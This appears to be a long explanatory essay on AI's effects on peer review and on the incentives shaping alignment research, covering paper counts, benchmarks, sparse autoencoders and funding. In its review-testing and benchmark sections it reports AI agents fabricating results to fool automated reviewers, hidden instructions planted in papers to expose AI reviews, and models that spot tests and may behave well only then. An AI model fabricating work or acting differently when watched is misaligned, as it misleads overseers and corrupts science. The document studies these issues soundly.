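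ICLR submissions grew twelvefold between 2019 and 2026, yet reviews per paper rose from 3.0 to 3.9 and the average review grew from 404 words to 439 (*Execution and Evaluation*, 2026). One reason is that ICLR has asked for a reviewer from each submission since 2025, though not all submissions come with one. Length is also a poor measure of effort now, because a language model can write 439 words in seconds.

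### More papers and less informative prose

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known estimate of how AI affects scientists' output. The researchers searched the abstracts of 2.1 million papers posted online between 2018 and June 2024 for word patterns typical of a language model. They treated a scientist's first flagged paper as the start of her AI use, then compared her output before and after with that of similar scientists who had no flagged papers.

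Output rose by 36% among AI users on arXiv, 53% on a biology server and 60% on a social science server. The gains ranged from 24% for scientists with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries to 89% for scientists with Asian names at institutions in Asia. This fits the idea that AI saves the most time for people who write in a second language.

Kusumegi and colleagues say they have not shown cause and effect. One difficulty is that a scientist can be flagged as an AI user only when she posts a paper, and she posts more papers during a productive spell. The estimate may therefore credit AI with a burst of work that had already begun. *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026) examines this timing problem and defends the association.

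Kusumegi and colleagues also found that good prose has become a worse guide to good research. Papers with more complex language were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they were written without AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024 showed the same reversal. Publication is a rough measure of quality here, since the papers had at most 18 months to get published. Still, reviewers who can no longer use the writing as a sign of care may rely more on an author's reputation or university, which would help established scientists.

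The evidence is mixed on whether AI narrows what scientists work on. Qianyue Hao and colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2026 that AI tools narrow the focus of science as a whole. Kusumegi and colleagues found that AI users cited more books and slightly newer, less famous papers. Both could be right, because scientists can read more widely and still converge on the same subjects.

Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, looked for a break in the trend in vocabulary diversity across 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. They measured diversity by how little the vocabulary of two randomly chosen papers overlapped. It stayed flat in physics and mathematics. In computer science it fell almost in a straight line from 2015, slowing slightly after 2021, so the narrowing began well before chatbots. In the health and life sciences, diversity seemed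 to fall faster after 2022, but most of that came from standard statements about matters such as licences and authors' roles. When Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 such phrases, the trend became much flatter.

This is good evidence against a sudden narrowing, but it covers only three years after ChatGPT's release, and two papers with similar vocabulary can address different questions.

### How authors and reviewers change each other's choices

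Overloaded reviewers may check papers less carefully, and authors may respond with papers that suit careless reviewers. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, by Hongze Liu and three co-authors (November 2026), models this feedback loop. In the model, authors and reviewers both switch strategies when another would benefit them more, unlike the labs in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation.

Each author chooses between acceptance-seeking work, planned around what reviewers reward, and exploratory work, whose reception is less certain. Each reviewer chooses between careful assessment and superficial assessment, which relies on easily checked signs of merit such as polish, familiar structure or an automated score. Authors and reviewers can use AI for any of these four activities.

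Let x be the share of authors who do acceptance-seeking work and y the share of reviews that are superficial. Then

author's gain from choosing acceptance-seeking work = α + βy

reviewer's gain from choosing superficial assessment = γ + κx

A negative gain means that the other choice pays better. An invented example shows where α and β come from. Suppose an accepted paper is worth 1 to its author, and costs and chances are as follows:

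| | Acceptance-seeking work | Exploratory work |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the author | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Chance of acceptance, careful review | 30% | 70% |
| Chance of acceptance, superficial review | 70% | 30% |
| Author's payoff, careful review | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Author's payoff, superficial review | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The payoff from acceptance-seeking work is 0.3 lower than that from exploratory work when all reviews are careful (α = −0.3), and 0.5 higher when all are superficial. The difference between these two figures is β = 0.8.

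For reviewers, suppose γ = −0.2 and κ = 0.6. When nobody submits acceptance-seeking papers, a reviewer loses 0.2 by reviewing superficially, because she values an accurate judgement more than the time she would save. As these papers spread, her load grows and saving time becomes more attractive. If every author writes them, she gains 0.4 by reviewing superficially.

When β and κ are positive, the model has two stable outcomes if

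α < 0 < α + β and γ < 0 < γ + κ

In words, authors must get a higher payoff from exploratory work when all reviews are careful, and from acceptance-seeking work when all reviews are superficial. Reviewers must prefer careful assessment when all authors explore, and superficial assessment when none do. The example meets these conditions. Authors switch to acceptance-seeking work once more than 37.5% of reviews (−α/β) are superficial, and reviewers switch to superficial assessment once more than one third of authors (−γ/κ) do acceptance-seeking work.

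A community below both thresholds settles on exploratory work and careful review, while one above both settles on acceptance-seeking work and superficial review. When a community is above one threshold and below the other, the outcome depends on whether authors or reviewers adapt faster. Suppose half the authors do acceptance-seeking work but only 20% of reviews are superficial. Authors then have reason to explore more, while reviewers have reason to check less. If both groups adapt at the same speed, the community ends up with careful review, but if reviewers adapt three times as fast, it ends up with superficial review.

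Reviewers accept 70% of papers in either outcome, so the number of publications doesn't show which outcome a field has reached. If an acceptance-seeking paper has 0.6 times the scientific value of an exploratory one, the value per submission falls 40%, from 0.7 to 0.42. If it has twice the value, the field is better off with superficial review. The model gives no way to tell which is true.

AI could push a community over the threshold by reducing the effort that acceptance-seeking work takes. If that effort falls from 0.1 to zero while exploratory work takes as much as before, authors switch once 25% of reviews are superficial. Speed could matter more. An author who can write three acceptance-seeking papers in the time one exploratory paper takes earns 3 × 0.2, or 0.6, even if every review is careful. This is more than the 0.5 she would get from exploring, so the careful outcome disappears.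 In Liu and co-authors' own example, two papers are enough. But AI might also reduce the effort that exploratory work takes, which would have the opposite effect.

The superficial outcome is hard to leave because neither side gains by changing alone. In the invented example, a conference could end it by having outside experts carefully judge more than 62.5% of submissions, or by giving careful reviewers a reward worth more than 0.4. The reward can be temporary if it lasts until careful review and exploratory work sustain each other.

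The model's inputs are illustrative, both in this example and in Liu and co-authors' paper. The model is not a forecast for any particular conference, and nobody has measured α, β, γ and κ for a real one.

### Tests of automated reviewers

The model's loop depends on superficial review favouring papers written to gain acceptance. Some evidence that it does comes from BadScientist, a test that Liu and co-authors cite. AI agents ran no real experiments, wrote papers with fabricated results, and submitted them to automated reviewers. The reviewers accepted up to 82% of the papers, and some gave scores high enough for acceptance even while raising concerns about integrity. The papers were designed to fool these systems, and the test included no human reviewers or conferences, so the figure is weak evidence of how many fabricated papers get published.

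Another study they cite found that changing a paper's rhetoric but not its content also changed its scores from AI reviewers. Other researchers found that language models focus more on technical validity and less on novelty than human experts do, which fits the Austrian grant study. But an analysis of more than 125,000 paper-review pairs found no built-in preference for AI-written papers after accounting for quality. The fully automated reviews in that analysis did a poor job of separating good papers from bad ones.

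Automated reviewers can also give the same paper different scores. Voss (2026), in *56.5% Score Drift*, reports a University of Auckland study in which the most consistent model gave identical scores in all ten attempts for only 56.5% of papers. The test is strict because a single different score counts as a failure.

The loop also depends on reviewers cutting corners as their load grows, and they certainly use AI. The detection company Pangram estimated that 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were written entirely by AI, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). The estimate has not been peer reviewed, and ICLR considers such detectors far from perfect, but a similar test on reviews from 2022 found almost none.

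Some reviewers use AI even when the rules forbid it. In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), another large conference, assigned reviewers to one of two policies. One banned AI, and the other allowed it for help in understanding a paper but not for judging it or writing the review. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 22.5% of respondents under the ban admitted using AI, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy admitted using it in a forbidden way. Scores and decisions were almost the same under both policies. But because the experiment compared policies and so many reviewers broke them, it can't show what happens when AI replaces a reviewer's judgement.

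ICML also hid instructions in the papers so that an AI system would add telltale phrases to its review. It flagged about 800 reviews that broke the ban and rejected about 500 papers by the reviewers responsible, according to *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*. The essay mainly argues that conference review was already meaningless and that overworked people turn to AI in response to a bad process. If so, the superficial outcome may be older than AI. None of this evidence shows whether a heavier load makes the same reviewer check less, which is what κ measures.

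AI could break the loop if it made careful checking take less effort. In the AAAI conference's 2026 round, each of 22,977 papers received one labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026). The information a reviewer has may matter more than who the reviewer is. In a study of automated research that Liu and co-authors cite, an auditor who saw only the manuscript detected hidden flaws with 53.7% accuracy, barely better than guessing. Accuracy rose to 81.5% when the auditor had the records of how the system did the work.

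In a larger trial on the platform alphaXiv between August and November 2026, AI agents from 35 laboratories produced 936 studies in 12 weeks (*Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом*, 2026). The agents reviewed each other's work by rerunning the code, which exposed errors that were not visible in the text. Two AI judges then compared 202 of the studies with recent human papers without knowing which were which. They gave the agents' work 9.02 out of 10 for experimental rigour, against 7.00 for the human papers, but rated it lower for novelty (7.05 against 7.45) and significance (7.04 against 7.34). AI judges may share the agents' biases, so human experts need to check these scores. Even though reviewers could rerun everything, the agents often chose familiar topics and small variations on existing tests, and people still had to work out which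 of the 936 results mattered.

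## Alignment research in universities and at conferences

A doctoral student who works on alignment usually needs papers at the large machine learning conferences to get her next job, so she has to consider what those conferences accept as well as what the problem needs. The best known are ICLR, ICML and Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). In 2026, *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* counted the safety papers among everything the three had accepted since 2019:

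| Year | Papers on safety | All papers accepted | Safety as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

By early September 2026, two conferences had already accepted more safety papers that year than all three did in 2025. The count did not yet include NeurIPS, whose *Call For Papers 2026* (2026) set 24 September as the date for notifying authors. The growth of the conferences explains little of this increase. If safety had kept its 2019 share, the 2026 figure would be about 40.

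For the count, a language model read the title and abstract of each of the 55,794 accepted papers and sorted the papers into four classes: safety of advanced AI, reliability and explainability, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities. It then assigned each safety paper one of 17 topics.

Abstracts are hard to classify because authors also use them to advertise their work. A student studying how small changes to a picture fool a classifier might have presented the work as a puzzle about accuracy in 2019 and as a safety risk in 2026. Some of the growth could therefore be relabelling, and nobody has measured how much. The count also leaves out workshop papers, preprints and blog posts, where much alignment research appears. It doesn't measure how much a paper would reduce extreme risks, because its makers found that language models judged this poorly.

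### What a broader definition does to the total

*Whose Safety?* (2026) reports a separate count that also covered AI ethics conferences. Its shares are close to those in the table, at 1.5% in 2023, 4.0% in 2024 and 6.4% in 2025. This agreement makes it less likely that the jump after 2023 is an artifact of one classifier.

Other counts use wider definitions. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), searches six conferences for keywords on "responsible AI", which includes privacy, fairness and transparency. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University, uses the widest definition and covers English-language research wherever it appeared.

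| Count | Period | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | 2025 | 744 | 6.1% of three conferences |
| *Whose Safety?* | 2025 | 1,282 | 6.4% of mainstream and ethics conferences |
| Stanford HAI | 2025 | 1,521 | About 8% at each general conference |
| ETO | 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | About 2% of AI research |

The definition changes the growth rate even more than the total. Between 2019 and 2025 the narrow count rose 83-fold, while Stanford HAI's rose less than fivefold, from 329. Papers that meet Stanford HAI's definition have made up a flat share of the general conferences since 2019, so on that definition attention to the harms of AI has only kept pace with the field.

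The count also depends on the method. Stanford HAI found 641 papers on security and safety at six conferences in 2025, fewer than the 744 counted at three conferences under the narrower definition. Keyword searches seem to miss many papers, perhaps because the field's vocabulary changes quickly.

A broader definition of AI safety can still leave out the work that people worry is missing. ETO's *How we define AI safety* includes robustness, explainability and biased data, but a paper that mainly reframes a problem or poses new questions is less likely to qualify. A researcher who thinks nobody has yet stated the alignment problem properly would find little work like hers among the 45,000 papers.

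People who study present harms would also object to treating the narrow count as all of alignment research. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found two literatures with few links between them. Researchers in both complain of too little investment in alignment, but they disagree about what the word means.

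### Why some topics have hundreds of papers and others have nine

The narrow count's largest topics, and a few of its smallest, are as follows:

| Topic | What it studies | Papers, 2019–2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | How a system's internal workings explain its behaviour | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | How to train systems to behave as intended | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness | How systems cope with inputs designed to fool them | 298 | 13% |
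| Red-teaming | Attacks that reveal a system's weaknesses | 286 | 12% |
| Safeguards | Filters and other barriers to harmful use | 199 | 9% |
| Scalable oversight | How to supervise work that people can't easily check | 164 | 7% |
| Scheming and deception | Systems that hide their aims | 34 | 1.5% |
| Agent foundations | The mathematical theory of goal-directed agents | 27 | 1.2% |
| Control | How to use a system safely even if it is misaligned | 9 | 0.4% |

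Interpretability has about 24 times as many papers as agent foundations, a ratio that could have arisen in several ways. For example, six times as many people might work on interpretability, each writing twice as many papers, which conferences accept twice as often (6 × 2 × 2 = 24). The number of people depends partly on jobs and money, the number of papers per person partly on how tractable the subject is, and the acceptance rate partly on reviewers. A list of accepted papers doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

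Tractability surely explains part of the difference. An interpretability student can download an open model and have a publishable result within months. A theorist may spend a year on a definition that turns out to be useless, and even if the definition is useful, machine learning reviewers may not be able to judge it.

But tractability can't explain why control has only nine papers, since control researchers run experiments on ordinary language models, much as red-teamers do. The topic is young, and the conference count may understate how active it is because many of its results appear as preprints and posts. The classifier also gave each paper a single topic, so a control experiment that used one model to watch another may be among the 53 papers on monitoring.

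There is some evidence that career incentives draw people into safety research as a whole. ETO found that safety articles averaged 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles overall. A few famous papers can raise an average a lot, but a student who looked only at these figures would choose safety. Most of the newcomers are ordinary academics and company researchers. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to an organisation or funder that specialises in safety. In 2026, only 150 of 954 did, though the search for links misses some.

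*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* is harsher on the newcomers. Its author, a former trader new to the field, used an AI model to build a database of nearly 4,000 safety papers and concluded that most were not substantive and came from people seeking citations and good jobs. This is one person's impression, and he also says the database helps him find useful papers. ICLR publishes the submissions it rejects, so a more informative test would be to classify those by topic and see whether theoretical papers are rejected more often than experimental ones with similar reviews of their correctness.

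Acceptance by conferences can't be the whole explanation, since similar gaps appear in a survey that also covers informal work. Arb Research, a consulting group, publishes a yearly *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety*. For the 2025 edition it processed every alignment paper on arXiv and every post on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, and it sorted the work into research agendas. A companion page, *Orthodox Problems* (2025), gives the number of agendas that address each of 13 problems from a 2023 list by a researcher known as davidad:

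| Problem | Agendas |
|---|---|
| Goals learned in training may not carry over to new situations | 29 |
| A superintelligent system can fool its human supervisors | 26 |
| Human values are fragile and hard to specify | 24 |
| A superintelligent system can hack the software that supervises it | 13 |
| Systems with different goals will all seek power and self-preservation | 8 |
| Systems have reason to resist shutdown or correction | 6 |
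| Plans that would prevent catastrophe may be too complex to check | 0 |

These figures count agendas, not effort. One agenda may be a single theorist's project, while Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work on another, the routine correction of models' behaviour after training. Most agendas also appear under several problems, often because of a hoped-for benefit. Davidad's list represents one school of thought, and the review itself calls the problems "noncanonical".

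Given those cautions, the neglect seems to be concentrated in problems that nobody knows how to turn into an experiment, such as checking a plan too complex for any human to follow. The figures don't show general neglect of the hard problems. Many researchers consider supervising a system that can deceive people the central problem, and it has 26 agendas.

Arb Research admits that its review has the same bias. It tries to include early and obscure ideas but says that it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning things people can already write a paper about. This resembles the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where searching is easy instead of where the answer is likely to be. When the review lists no work on a problem, it may be that nobody is working on it or that the people working on it have nothing to publish yet.

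### Safety scores that rise with general ability

Researchers who choose a legible problem often measure their progress with a benchmark. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues tested whether such progress was real. They gave each of dozens of language models a single capability score, based on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and compared the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on each safety benchmark.

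Their measure, Spearman's correlation, depends only on ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank the same on both tests except that the third and fourth swap places, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9. A safety benchmark that correlates this strongly with the capability score adds little information to it.

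Many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability, including a popular test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Others, such as tests of whether models flatter their users, did not. The result could depend on the formula used for scoring. Researchers often use the Brier score to measure how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The score is the average squared difference between the probability a model gives to its answer and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence, while another is right 60% of the time and always states 60%. Confidence matches accuracy perfectly in both, yet the more accurate model scores 0.09 and the other 0.24. A developer who only made a model more knowledgeable could therefore report a gain in safety.

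A safety gain that comes from better general abilities can still be real. A self-driving car that recognises pedestrians better is safer, even though better recognition is a general ability. *Safetywashing* objects that safety researchers add little by working on what capability researchers will improve anyway. A low correlation with general capabilities also doesn't make a benchmark valid, because a test full of random errors would have one too. The paper measured its correlations on the models of 2024, so the specific figures may no longer hold.

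In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and reported that only 16% came with statistical tests for comparing models. Joe Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models can often tell a test from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A good score therefore does little to rule out the possibility that worries many alignment researchers most, that a system behaves well only when it recognises a test. Stanford HAI reports that several leading models earned good safety ratings under normal use, but that every model tested was less safe when testers used prompts designed to break its defences.

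This evidence points to poor measurement more than to lock-in. Developers kept using SWE-bench Verified because all their rivals reported scores on it. According to Stanford HAI, nearly all leading developers publish results on capability benchmarks, but few consistently publish results on responsible AI benchmarks. No safety benchmark seems to have become so standard that leaving it out would embarrass a company. A student has more to lose by leaving out a benchmark, since a reviewer may ask why she skipped a familiar test, but nobody has counted how often this happens.

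### Sparse autoencoders before and after 2025

Sparse autoencoders give a better test of lock-in, because so many interpretability researchers adopted them. A language model represents each piece of text as a list of thousands of numbers, its activations, and a single number usually plays a part in many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder tries to rewrite the list x as a sum of a few meaningful parts:

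x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is a direction that may correspond to a concept, such as a city or a programming error. Each f is the strength of that concept in the text and is usually zero, and b is a constant. Training reduces

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term penalises a poor copy of the activations, the second penalises using many concepts at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers hoped to use this method to find concepts such as deception and watch for them.

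The two terms also served as convenient proxy measures. A researcher could publish a new design that copied the activations more accurately with fewer concepts, without showing that it helped detect deception. In 2023, researchers reported readable concepts in small models, and by 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had applied the method to much larger ones. Google DeepMind also released hundreds of trained autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models, which saved students the expense of training their own. As in Arthur's model of competing technologies, each contribution made the approach more attractive to newcomers.

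In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was making research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The team had tried to use them to recognise harmful requests, including kinds absent from the training data. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's raw activations, did this almost perfectly. Classifiers built on the autoencoders' concepts did worse, especially on unfamiliar kinds of request. The team still thought autoencoders could help researchers explore a model when they didn't know what to look for.

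An Anthropic experiment from the same month supports that exception. Researchers trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, using methods that included sparse autoencoders. The fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, failed. Since the successful teams had several tools, the experiment doesn't show how much the autoencoders contributed.

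Google DeepMind's team moved towards what it calls pragmatic interpretability, which starts from a safety problem and uses the simplest tool that works. The Shallow Review's page *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on this agenda. The 2025 review still describes sparse autoencoders as an active agenda, and Google DeepMind released a second collection of them in December 2025.

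A leading team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders within about two years of the method becoming popular, which is faster than fusion reactor projects or medical specialities change course. The team had salaried staff and a reputation that could survive a negative result. A student in the third year of a thesis on the method would have found it harder to stop. The conference count groups all interpretability papers together, so it doesn't show whether universities also cut back.

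### Ten papers and no independent verification

Google DeepMind's team had to test its own favoured tool, and checks by outsiders may be even rarer than such self-tests. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) looked for outside checks in a pilot study of ten alignment papers. Four were on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains models on people's judgements, three on red-teaming and safety evaluation, two on interpretability and one on robustness.

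| What the paper contained | Papers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case or adversarial results | 4 of 10 | 16.8–68.7% |
| Adequate disclosure of materials | 1 of 10 | 1.8–40.4% |
| Independent verification of the central claim | 0 of 10 | 0–27.8% |
| A substantive discussion of limitations | 9 of 10 | 59.6–98.2% |
| Complete reporting | 1 of 10 | 1.8–40.4% |

When a sample of n papers contains no examples, the upper end of the interval Navaie uses is

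z² / (n + z²)

where z is 1.96. For ten papers this gives 27.8%, so the result is compatible with more than a quarter of alignment papers citing independent checks. If the planned study of at least 30 papers also finds none, the upper limit will fall to about 11%. The formula assumes that the papers are a random sample and that the coding is correct. Navaie coded all ten alone, so nobody can yet say whether a second reader would agree.

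The measure is harsh because a paper counted as verified only if it cited a replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its own central claim. Most independent checks happen after publication, so the original paper can't cite them. Without figures for other fields, it is also unclear whether alignment is unusual. Navaie uses the result to support a proposed code for safety research, but it is better evidence that authors seldom arrange checks before publishing than that the checks never happen.

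All four papers that reported worst-case results were on red-teaming, safety evaluation or robustness, which study attacks. None of the six papers on human feedback or interpretability reported any. If the larger study confirms this difference, it would matter more than the missing replications, because a training method that works on average may still fail in the rare cases that alignment researchers care about most.

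### What reviewers add

The case for conference research is that reviewers make authors say exactly what they have achieved. An alignment researcher can spend years refining a theory that she and a few friends find convincing. To publish at ICML, she has to state a claim, test it and compare her method with a simpler one. That kind of comparison exposed the weakness of sparse autoencoders.

Conferences have also published criticism of popular tools. NeurIPS accepted *Safetywashing*, and in 2025 ICML accepted two studies in which sparse autoencoders performed worse than simple baselines. These decisions are hard to reconcile with the idea that reviewers reward only work that extends existing methods. But Google DeepMind's team reported its negative results on sparse autoencoders in a forum post, where it could publish quickly and say frankly what it planned to drop.

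Legible problems also attract people to the field. Most people who wrote the 2026 safety papers had no identified connection to the specialist organisations, and they might never have worked on alignment if its only open questions had been philosophical. Alignment researchers might also benefit from the kind of discipline that DARPA's word counts brought to speech recognition, even if their own first measures are poor.

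In speech recognition, a better score usually meant a better system, because transcribing the right words was close to what DARPA wanted. In alignment research, nobody has a score that tracks whether a system more capable than its supervisors will do what they intend. Reviewers can reject a careless experiment on today's models, but they have little basis for judging whether a careful one will still be relevant to such a system.

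## Alignment research in nonprofits, fellowships and grant programmes

Many alignment researchers work outside universities. A newcomer may spend a few months on a fellowship, live on a grant for a year or so, and then join a nonprofit, a government institute or an AI company. This route doesn't formally require conference papers, so it could suit work on problems that conferences neglect. But its early stages are short, and at each one someone has to judge from a few months' work whether the researcher should continue.

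### From a twelve-week fellowship to a job

One of the larger fellowships is MATS, which a nonprofit of the same name runs mainly in Berkeley and London. It pairs newcomers with mentors from AI companies, nonprofits and government institutes. For the round starting in January 2027, applicants first answer questions, name two references and take a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who want to do experimental work then take one or two assessments of their research taste and technical skill, including a coding test of three to five hours. Mentors often interview the remaining candidates. A matching process then combines the mentors' rankings with the candidates' own.

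MATS fellowships last 12 weeks and provide a $19,200 stipend, free housing and food, and a computing budget. The summer 2026 round was the largest up to then, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*.

Most MATS fellows continue with funding for another 6 to 12 months after the main programme. MATS puts the share at about 75%, but at over 80% in its notice for autumn 2026, which lists a stipend of $7,680 a month. Extensions depend on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's milestones from the main programme.

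Milestones from a twelve-week fellowship are weak evidence of progress on a problem that may take ten years to solve. The mentor's endorsement could partly make up for this, because a mentor who sees a fellow every week knows how hard she has worked. In Gross and Bergstrom's model of risk-taking in science, the bias towards safe projects disappears when effort is visible.

Fellows also have reason to think that papers matter. MATS advertises more than 215 publications, 17,000 citations and an organisational h-index of 59, up from 37 in its call for summer 2026. It doesn't list these counts among its criteria for an extension, but a fellow who wants a job afterwards may still infer that publishing will help her. One junior researcher wrote in an online discussion that a single good paper helps a lot with later applications, and that short grants and the need for visible progress had prolonged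 a habit of "paper grind".

Three quarters of the people who took part before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. Mentors influence what fellows work on from the start, because fellows apply to "streams", each led by mentors with a shared research agenda. If few mentors work on a problem, few fellows will, even if more would have chosen it themselves.

### Grants from a government institute

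The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI models, has also funded outside researchers. Its Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, offered universities and nonprofits £50,000 to £200,000 per project. According to AISI's *Grants*, it normally pays monthly in arrears, after researchers have reported on their milestones. This suits a project to build a test for AI models, but milestones would be much harder to write for a theorist who can't predict what she will understand by a given date.

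AISI's larger programme, the Alignment Project, received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about 7.5% of applications, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The first selection considered relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability. Feasibility and actionability seem to favour problems with an obvious starting point, but the programme also funded a good deal of theory, including work by economists who study rules and incentives and by researchers developing a more predictable way to train AI systems.

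Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. When AISI announced the awards in February 2026, it promised another round that summer. On the programme's website, *The Alignment Project*, AISI later described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though it expected other academic grants. In October the government promised AISI another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, but this was for the institute as a whole. A researcher who narrowly missed the first round and spent the spring improving her proposal may have had nowhere to submit it.

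### One funder behind most of the money

The largest charitable funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. In the count of papers at the three big machine learning conferences, 120 safety papers acknowledged Open Philanthropy's support. Among philanthropic funders, the Long-Term Future Fund came next with 10 papers, followed by the Future of Life Institute with 8.

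Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building grew from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expected them to exceed $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Coefficient's field-building programme often supports people for several years, with an average grant of around $300,000, according to UC Santa Cruz's notice *Open call*.

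*AI Safety Funder Bulletin* compares Coefficient with other large funders:

| Funder | Given to AI safety in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |

Coefficient provided about 82% of these four funders' money in 2025, and its expected share for 2026 is about 59%. These shares are rough. The table leaves out other funders, some grants may appear twice, and the 2025 figure for Coefficient is higher than the one Coefficient itself gives.

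Concentration of funding matters most for unusual projects. Suppose such a project has a 20% chance of appealing to any one funder. If one funder holds all the money, that is the project's chance of support. If five funders decide independently, the chance that at least one supports it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The benefit would be smaller in practice because real funders talk to each other and consult some of the same experts. They also support the same organisations. The nonprofit FAR.AI raised over $30 million in 2025 from several funders, with Coefficient among the main ones, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

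Unlike five small funders, a dominant funder can look at all its projects together, reserve money for a neglected problem, and pay for a whole new organisation at once.

The Long-Term Future Fund, a distant second in the conference count, is closing. Its operator, EA Funds, is replacing it with a Transformative AI Fund that is meant to make early, fast grants and tolerate failure. No one can judge the new fund's tolerance for failure until its first unsuccessful grantees report back.

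### How many people work on what

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety and 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. His 2022 estimates were 300 and 100. In his models, the number of technical organisations grows by 24% a year and technical staff by 21%, a rate that would double the staff in less than four years.

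McAleese looked at each organisation's website, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then made what he calls an intuitive guess at its number of safety researchers. He listed 30 at Google DeepMind, while a reader thought its safety team had more than 40. His growth rate is less reliable than his total, because he assumes that every organisation has always been its present size. He therefore counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, when it was founded, which makes the early field look too large and its growth too slow. He also missed people who work on safety at organisations that don't specialise in it.

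His list shows roughly how people divide between topics. The active organisations he classed under interpretability have 122 people in total, those under agent foundations have 8, and another organisation, which does "theoretical AI safety research", has 4. He gave each organisation a single label, so all 40 of his Anthropic researchers count as interpretability, and some groups with that label do a lot of theory. But the gap is too large for labelling alone to explain, and it resembles the gap in conference papers.

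### Who stays and who leaves

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks this imbalance comes largely from selection. In his December 2024 forum post *The Field of AI Alignment*, he imagines two newcomers on a fellowship or short grant. One of them, Alice, works on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. In other versions she burns out, or her funders notice that she has produced nothing and stop paying.

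Bob works on debate, a method in which AI systems argue for different answers to help a person judge them. He has some small but tangible results, so he carries on and his funders keep supporting him. Wentworth believes Bob has made no progress on any problem likely to decide whether alignment succeeds. But a funder can easily see that Bob is making progress on something, though not how much it matters.

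Alice stops working on the hard problem because she thinks she is stuck and her funders see no results. Both judgments are correct, and nobody has to be foolish or dishonest for this to happen.

To see how strong this effect could be, suppose 50 people start on an easy kind of problem and 50 on a hard kind. After each round of grants, 80% of the first group and 20% of the second have their grants renewed or choose to continue. Whichever kind matters more, three rounds would leave about 26 people on the easy kind (50 × 0.8³) and fewer than one on the hard kind (50 × 0.2³ = 0.4).

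A real field also recruits. If 50 newcomers join each kind every round, the number of people on it levels off at

50 / (1 − renewal rate)

The table shows what this does to experience:

| | Easy kind | Hard kind |
|---|---|---|
| Renewal rate | 80% | 20% |
| People once numbers level off | 250 | 62.5 |
| Of these, people with at least three renewals | 128 | 0.5 |

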